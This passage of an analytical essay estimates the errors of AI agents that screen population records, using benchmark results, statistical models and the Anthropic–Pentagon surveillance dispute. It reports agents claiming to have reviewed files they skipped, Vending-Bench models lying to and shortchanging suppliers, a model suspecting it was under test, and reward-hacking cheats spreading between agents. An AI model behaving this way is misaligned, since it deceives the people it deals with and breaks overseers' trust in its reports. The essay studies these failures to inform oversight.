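One safeguard is to have a second model read the record of each run. Advani tested how well five judge models, with five sets of instructions, could tell false success from real success. The best combination scored 0.64 on the same accuracy index used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the correct result, didn't help.

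The judges relied too much on confident language. When they compared failed runs where the agent claimed success with failed runs where it admitted failure, they scored between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than guessing. They rated the runs with claimed success as more likely to have succeeded.

A much simpler program, trained on the words and word pairs in the conversations, scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half its flags were wrong, so someone would still have to check each one against the database. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

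Those judges were fairly old models, but newer ones have trouble with a related, harder task. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in a failed run. The best result was 26.8% for software repair and 32.3% for command-line tasks. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either flagged too many good runs or passed too many bad ones.

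Rahman and colleagues trained a small checker, with 4 billion parameters, on the human annotations. Here too, the specialised model located first mistakes better than the large general-purpose judges. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The runs therefore contain signs of failure that a checker can learn to recognise. But training one requires many examples of mistakes that people have already found, and a new screening programme won't have those examples.

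Human supervisors can miss the same failures. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in its work but missed hidden defects, because they ran routine checks instead of looking for evidence of specific errors.

### Recalling facts, reading documents and using tools

A model can confabulate at different rates in different tasks. It may misremember a fact from its training, misstate a document it has just read, or misreport what a tool did. A screening agent needs its training mostly for general knowledge, such as how benefit rules work, but it should take what it writes about a particular person from documents and databases. A model that rarely makes mistakes when quizzed on facts from its training may therefore still be unreliable at screening.

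The closest evidence on recall in these studies comes from the fabrications in the 95 failed runs, though these include invented searches and checks as well as invented facts. Fabrication started 39% of the failures in one system and 7% in another, so the share may depend on how developers organise the agents and on the tasks. Neither figure measures the share of a model's factual statements that are false.

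Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Smyth and colleagues, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In 68% of runs, coding agents skipped supplied files that they had been asked to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap, so about 54% of all runs ended with an undisclosed gap. An agent that did the same with a person's file could report that it had found no evidence of innocence when it had not opened the documents that contained it. These rates are for unfinished reading; false statements in summaries may be much rarer.

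Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested what agents do when a tool malfunctions. Agents reported a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. This weakness matters for screening because a database that returns the wrong John Smith gives no error message. The 41% that agents did not report is a share of deliberately planted faults, and a real database might return very few wrong values.

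If the confirmation of an action gets lost, an agent may also repeat the action without checking whether it worked the first time. In a test by Li (2026), leading models duplicated an entry in 56–74% of episodes designed to provoke the error. Giving each entry a unique key, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat, lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Without such a key, one report about a person could appear in the file as two, and a later reader might take the second as corroboration.

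### Right once and right every time

A model that can answer a question may not answer it correctly every time. To measure this, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy in *Humanity's First Exam*, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change details such as the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

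The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 89% of the time. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

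The exam overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only original questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent reading typed text may do better than the models did here, though one reading scanned forms may not. The exam also involves no tools or long tasks. Its results still matter to anyone testing a screening agent, because a trial that runs each case once can't show whether the agent would reach the same verdict if the case were run again or the claimant had worded the form differently.

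### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which has the longest runs of the benchmarks described here, gives a model a vending machine and $500 to run a business for a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run involves many millions of tokens (pieces of text), and some suppliers are dishonest or fail to deliver.

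In the original 2025 version of the test, every model had at least some runs that broke down after it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its earlier text, so a larger memory alone might not have prevented them.

Newer models do well enough to make a profit on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, gives averages over six runs per model. The last column compares them with the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would make:

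| Model | Average money at the end | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than its predecessor, so a newer model isn't always better at this. But profit is a poor measure of error. A model can keep perfect track of its orders and still earn little because it bargains badly, and an average over six runs can hide one that collapsed.

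The September runs also produced false statements that served a purpose, so they were not confabulations. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories to use on suppliers and misled them about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice. An agent that has written down a bad rule can apply it for the rest of the run, just as it can reuse a false fact.

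Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a later result, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item about an Andon Labs post. The model asked throughout the simulated year whether it was in a test, and it recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat and go bankrupt. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real work, so error rates from simulations may be too high or too low. An agent that was equally suspicious of real records might mistake an ordinary inconsistency for a trap.

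### One long run or a million short ones

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether a system keeps information from one session to the next. An agency screening a million people could start a new run for each person and delete the agent's memory afterwards, instead of using one long run. Each run might then take 30 steps, and a mistake about one person couldn't affect the next.

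If the agent keeps its memory, mistakes can spread between files. It might wrongly conclude from an early case that everyone at a certain address belongs to a fraud ring, store that conclusion and apply it to hundreds of later claimants. Deleting the memory prevents this, but also stops the agent from using what it has correctly learned, such as the fact that two offices record dates differently. Deletion also doesn't prevent mistakes that the model tends to make in every file, with or without memory.

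AI agents can complete very long tasks when developers can divide the work into small, checkable parts. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step task by detecting errors locally and choosing results by a vote across several attempts. Voting removes random errors, but not errors that most attempts share. An inference about whether somebody meant to deceive a benefit office is also much harder to check than a small step in a well-defined task.

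None of these studies followed an agent screening people's records for days or weeks, so the error rate for that work has not been measured. Most of the runs with step-by-step human labels had a few dozen steps, and the runs that simulate a year involve a vending machine. To apply the short results to longer runs, we would need to know how the failure rate changes, and Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict that. Estimates for a screened population must therefore assume a rate.

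## Estimating the errors of agents that screen a population

In February 2026 a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over AI and mass surveillance became public. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

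In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, an article from the privacy group EPIC, Scott (2026) cites a New York Times report that the government had specifically wanted to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and browsing records. The Pentagon said that existing law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* objected that the Pentagon doesn't count purchased data as surveillance and hasn't revealed how much it buys. One military command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.

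In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by May it had signed deals with eight other companies. OpenAI, one of the eight, says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned the court in October, and Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

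The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, not how often an agent searching such data would accuse the wrong person. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often that would happen.

### Ten million files

All the numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose agents screen 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are targets. They flag 90% of the targets and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 900 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 8%.

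Suppose that the 0.1% covers only cases where an agent misjudges accurate evidence. An agent can also invent evidence. If it takes 50 steps over each file, and at each step there is a 0.01% chance that it writes down something false and incriminating, never corrects it and flags the person as a result, the chance of this happening somewhere in a file is

1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.5%

Inventions then add about 50,000 wrong flags to the original 10,000, and precision falls to 1.5%. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

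| Chance of an incriminating invention per step | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 60,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 497,000 | 0.2% |

The studies of long runs don't show which row is realistic. When people labelled coding and command-line runs step by step, they found that 3% to 5% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong. An invention rate of 0.01% would mean that only one in 300 to 500 such mistakes is a false accusation that survives to the verdict. The true share in screening work could be much higher or lower.

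Agents could also invent details that make a guilty person look innocent. If they did so at the same rate, they would lose only four or five of the 900 correct flags, because so few people are targets. Invented details therefore reduce precision far more than sensitivity, even if they are as likely to clear people as to accuse them.

Pollanen rearranges the precision formula to find the largest population a system can usefully screen. If there are *r* targets, the sensitivity is *s* and the false-positive rate is *q*, then at least a share α of the flags are correct as long as the population *n* satisfies

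n ≤ (1 − α)rs / (αq)

For half the flags to be correct, the limit is *rs/q*, which is 900,000 people for the original agents and about 150,000 when they invent evidence at the 0.01% rate. The agents in the example screen 10 million people, which is well above both limits.

This limit applies when the number of targets stays the same as the population grows. This would happen if an agency looking for the members of one gang extended its search from a city to the whole country. If the extra people include targets at the same rate as before, precision doesn't change.

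### The same check every month

If the agency repeats the original check, without inventions, every month for a year, it produces about 120,000 wrong flags in total. The number of people wrongly flagged depends on whether the errors are correlated.

| | Innocent people flagged at least once | Innocent people flagged at least three times |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors each month | 119,000 | 2 |
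| Half independent, half fixed | 65,000 | 5,000 |
| The same errors every month | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the agency acts on every flag as soon as it appears, independent errors affect 12 times as many people as fixed errors do. If it waits and acts only on people flagged in at least three months of the year, independent errors almost disappear. The agency would still catch nearly all the targets, provided that the agents' misses were also independent from month to month. Waiting doesn't help the 10,000 people who are wrongly flagged every month because of fixed errors.

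Real screening would have both errors that change from one run to the next and errors that repeat. An agent that invented a detail in January may well not invent it again in February if it starts from the original records. But an outdated citizenship record in SAVE will cause the same false flag every time.

More frequent checks also add less information than they seem to. Pollanen offers a rule of thumb for observations that are correlated over time. If a person's behaviour stays correlated for about 30 days, a year of daily observations contains only about as much information as six independent ones. Pollanen describes this method as heuristic, but it is clear that correlation reduces what repeated checks add. For example, someone who works next door to a suspect will appear near that suspect every weekday, so the 200th sighting adds little to the first.

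### Thousands of ways to look suspicious

A system that searches bulk data has many more chances to find a coincidence than one that checks a benefit claim. With Pollanen's threshold of 15 matches among 1,000 indicators, a system would flag about 2,260 innocent people out of 10 million. Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale, neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure.

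That conclusion is too strong if failure means low precision. Much of the paper counts a system as unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person, a standard that the Metropolitan Police's cameras also fail. Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 reduces the wrong flags among 10 million people from 2,260 to three or four. If real targets match 20 indicators on average, the same formula gives these results for 1,000 targets:

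| Threshold | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 matches | about 895 | about 2,260 | 28% |
| 20 matches | about 530 | 3 or 4 | 99% |

The agency loses about 365 targets, but its flags become highly reliable. Pollanen acknowledges that precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises, while the number of flags shrinks towards zero.

This calculation is weak because it treats the indicators as independent. Suppose they come in 200 groups of five that always match together, as when one bus route passes five places of interest. The average innocent person still matches five indicators, but reaching 20 now requires matching only four groups. An operator who assumed independence would expect the higher threshold to flag three or four innocent people, when it would actually flag about 190,000.

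False alarms also increase as a system collects more data, unless someone raises the threshold. In another of Pollanen's examples, a border system checks 100 indicators, each with a 1% chance of matching an innocent traveller, and flags anyone with at least five matches. It initially flags about 0.4% of innocent travellers. If the number of indicators grows by 50% a year, the system flags more than half of all travellers after four years. Doubling the threshold to ten delays that point by less than two years.

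Pollanen hasn't tested these predictions on a working surveillance system, and a language model weighs evidence rather than counting matches. But an agent told to report anything suspicious faces the same problem. The more records it reads about an innocent person, the more coincidences it will find, and it can usually write a plausible explanation that connects them.

### Reviewing the flags

An agency would normally have someone review the original 10,900 flags before acting on them. Suppose a reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. That leaves 810 targets and about 500 innocent people, so precision rises from 8% to 62%. If the reviewer instead keeps half the wrong flags, about 5,000 innocent people remain and precision reaches only 14%.

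| Share of wrong flags the reviewer keeps | Precision, original flags | Precision, with inventions at 0.01% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 21% |
| 50% | 14% | 3% |

Review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the reviewer's likelihood ratio, which is 18 for the careful reviewer (90% divided by 5%) and 1.8 for the careless one. For half of the kept flags to be correct, the reviewer needs a ratio of 11 with the original flags and about 66 with the inventions. For nine in ten to be correct, the reviewer needs 100 and about 600.

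The table's figures for the careful reviewer are also optimistic, because they assume that an invention is as easy to catch as any other mistake. If the reviewer reads only the agent's notes, an invented detail looks like strong evidence. A reviewer who removed 95% of the ordinary errors but only half the inventions would have a precision of about 3%.

The workload grows as well. At half an hour each, 10,900 flags take about 5,500 hours to review, and 60,700 take about 30,000. An agency that budgeted for 10,900 flags but received 60,700 would have about five minutes for each file.

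Experiments suggest that careful reviewers are rare. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists answered correctly about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced less than half the time. Psychologists call this tendency to accept what a machine recommends "automation bias". The radiologists chose between several categories rather than upholding or dismissing a flag, so the figures can't be used directly in the table, but they are closer to its second row than its first.

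People also make the opposite mistake and miss real targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in 10 did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. In the model, about one flag in 12 is correct, or one in 67 when the inventions are included. A reviewer who has dismissed 60 files in a row may dismiss the real target too.

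Automation bias therefore leads reviewers to keep innocent people under suspicion, while a long series of false alarms leads them to dismiss real targets. Both experiments used pictures, so it is unclear which effect is stronger for someone reading case files. In intelligence work, incentives may push reviewers toward accepting flags. Just Security notes that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. An agency could measure its own reviewers' error rates by adding files with known answers to their queue.

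A reviewer does best with evidence the agent never saw. HMRC's payroll check provided such evidence, because tax records showed a job in Britain even when the airline data lacked a return flight.

### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second language model could read 60,000 files without getting tired. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 810 of the correct flags and ten of the wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. But if it repeated one in ten of the first model's mistakes, 1,000 innocent people would remain flagged and precision would fall to 45%. If it repeated half of the mistakes, it would do no better than the careless human reviewer.

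*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and substantially more so when they share a developer or a base architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so using two of the best may give less protection than their individual scores suggest. The study's main measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question. A screening agency needs to know how often the second model errs on a case the first got wrong. The study's measure doesn't give that rate, because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no decision always agree.

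A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general-purpose language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster automated judges, on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at length. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. The study could not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human graders. If the human grades were doubtful, some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

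Agents that can read one another's work may also start to fail in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), about 20,000 agents across 17 experiments worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade, but it was free to report the fault. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when they saw only honest work.

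Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody reviewed the work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%.

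The cheating didn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. These results support starting a new run for each person and suggest keeping the notes passed between runs short.

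These percentages don't predict how often false accusations would spread, because Vaid studied only programming and cheating on a test is different from believing a false record. A closer parallel would be an agent that opens a colleague's completed file, sees that the system accepted "address verified" although nobody had verified it, and starts writing the same thing.

### Does mass screening have to fail?

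Some researchers argue that screening whole populations for rare problems can't work. In heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, the political scientist Vera Wilde and Gerd Gigerenzer, who directs a centre for risk literacy, warn politicians against asking what error rate would be acceptable. According to the article, even a rate of 0.001% could be devastating.

In the model, a false-positive rate of 0.001% would lead the agents to wrongly flag 100 people while correctly flagging 900 of 1,000 targets, a precision of 90%. With only ten targets, the same rate would produce nine correct flags and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 8%. The damage also depends on what happens to the people flagged, as it does with card fraud, so imprisoning 100 innocent people would be a disaster even at 90% precision.

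heise online also states that reducing false positives has to increase false negatives. As with the polygraph, that holds only at a given level of accuracy. Wilde accepts this in the essay *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, which discusses a Danish study of antibiotics for urinary infections. In a simulation, letting a model make some of the decisions cut unnecessary prescriptions by 15% to 20% while treating the same number of real infections. The model obeyed Bayes' rule like everything else and was simply better than doctors at sorting some of the patients.

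Wilde claims only that mass screening is "doomed to fail" when the problem is rare, the evidence is uncertain and the follow-up checks do harm. Rarity alone doesn't make it fail. British police cameras, for example, have a precision above 99% when they are in the right place with the right watchlist. Pollanen gives DNA as another example. The chance that an innocent person's profile matches is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles has only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing any coincidental match, leaving aside laboratory mistakes and close relatives.

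Low precision can also be acceptable if the next check is good. In a large New York collection of breast ultrasound scans discussed in *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, 26,843 of the 28,914 examinations that led to a biopsy were benign, a precision of about 7%, close to the model's 8%. Doctors accept this because a biopsy usually shows whether a patient has cancer, although Wilde points out that experts disagree about whether some early growths should count as cancer. Even a good second check can do harm, though, since biopsies hurt and frighten healthy people.

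The mathematical objection is therefore right about programmes whose stages have a combined likelihood ratio too low for the base rate, and for which no later test can separate the innocent from the guilty at an acceptable cost.

The usual proposal is to have people check every flag, which works when there are few enough flags to examine properly, when reviewers can consult evidence that the agent didn't produce, and when nothing happens to anyone until the review is finished. There must also be an answer that the review could find, because otherwise the reviewer can offer only a second opinion. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that predictions of violence often have no such answer, and OpenAI's referrals have the same problem.

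Searches of bulk data on Americans could fall on either side of this line. An agent looking for the phone that was at three crime scenes would produce a lead that detectives could test. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of an analyst asking a model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to take part in a protest against immigration officers. Like the DEI label on the humanities grants, "unAmerican" has no agreed definition. A prediction about who will protest can be checked after the protest, but even a correct one would identify someone exercising a constitutional right.
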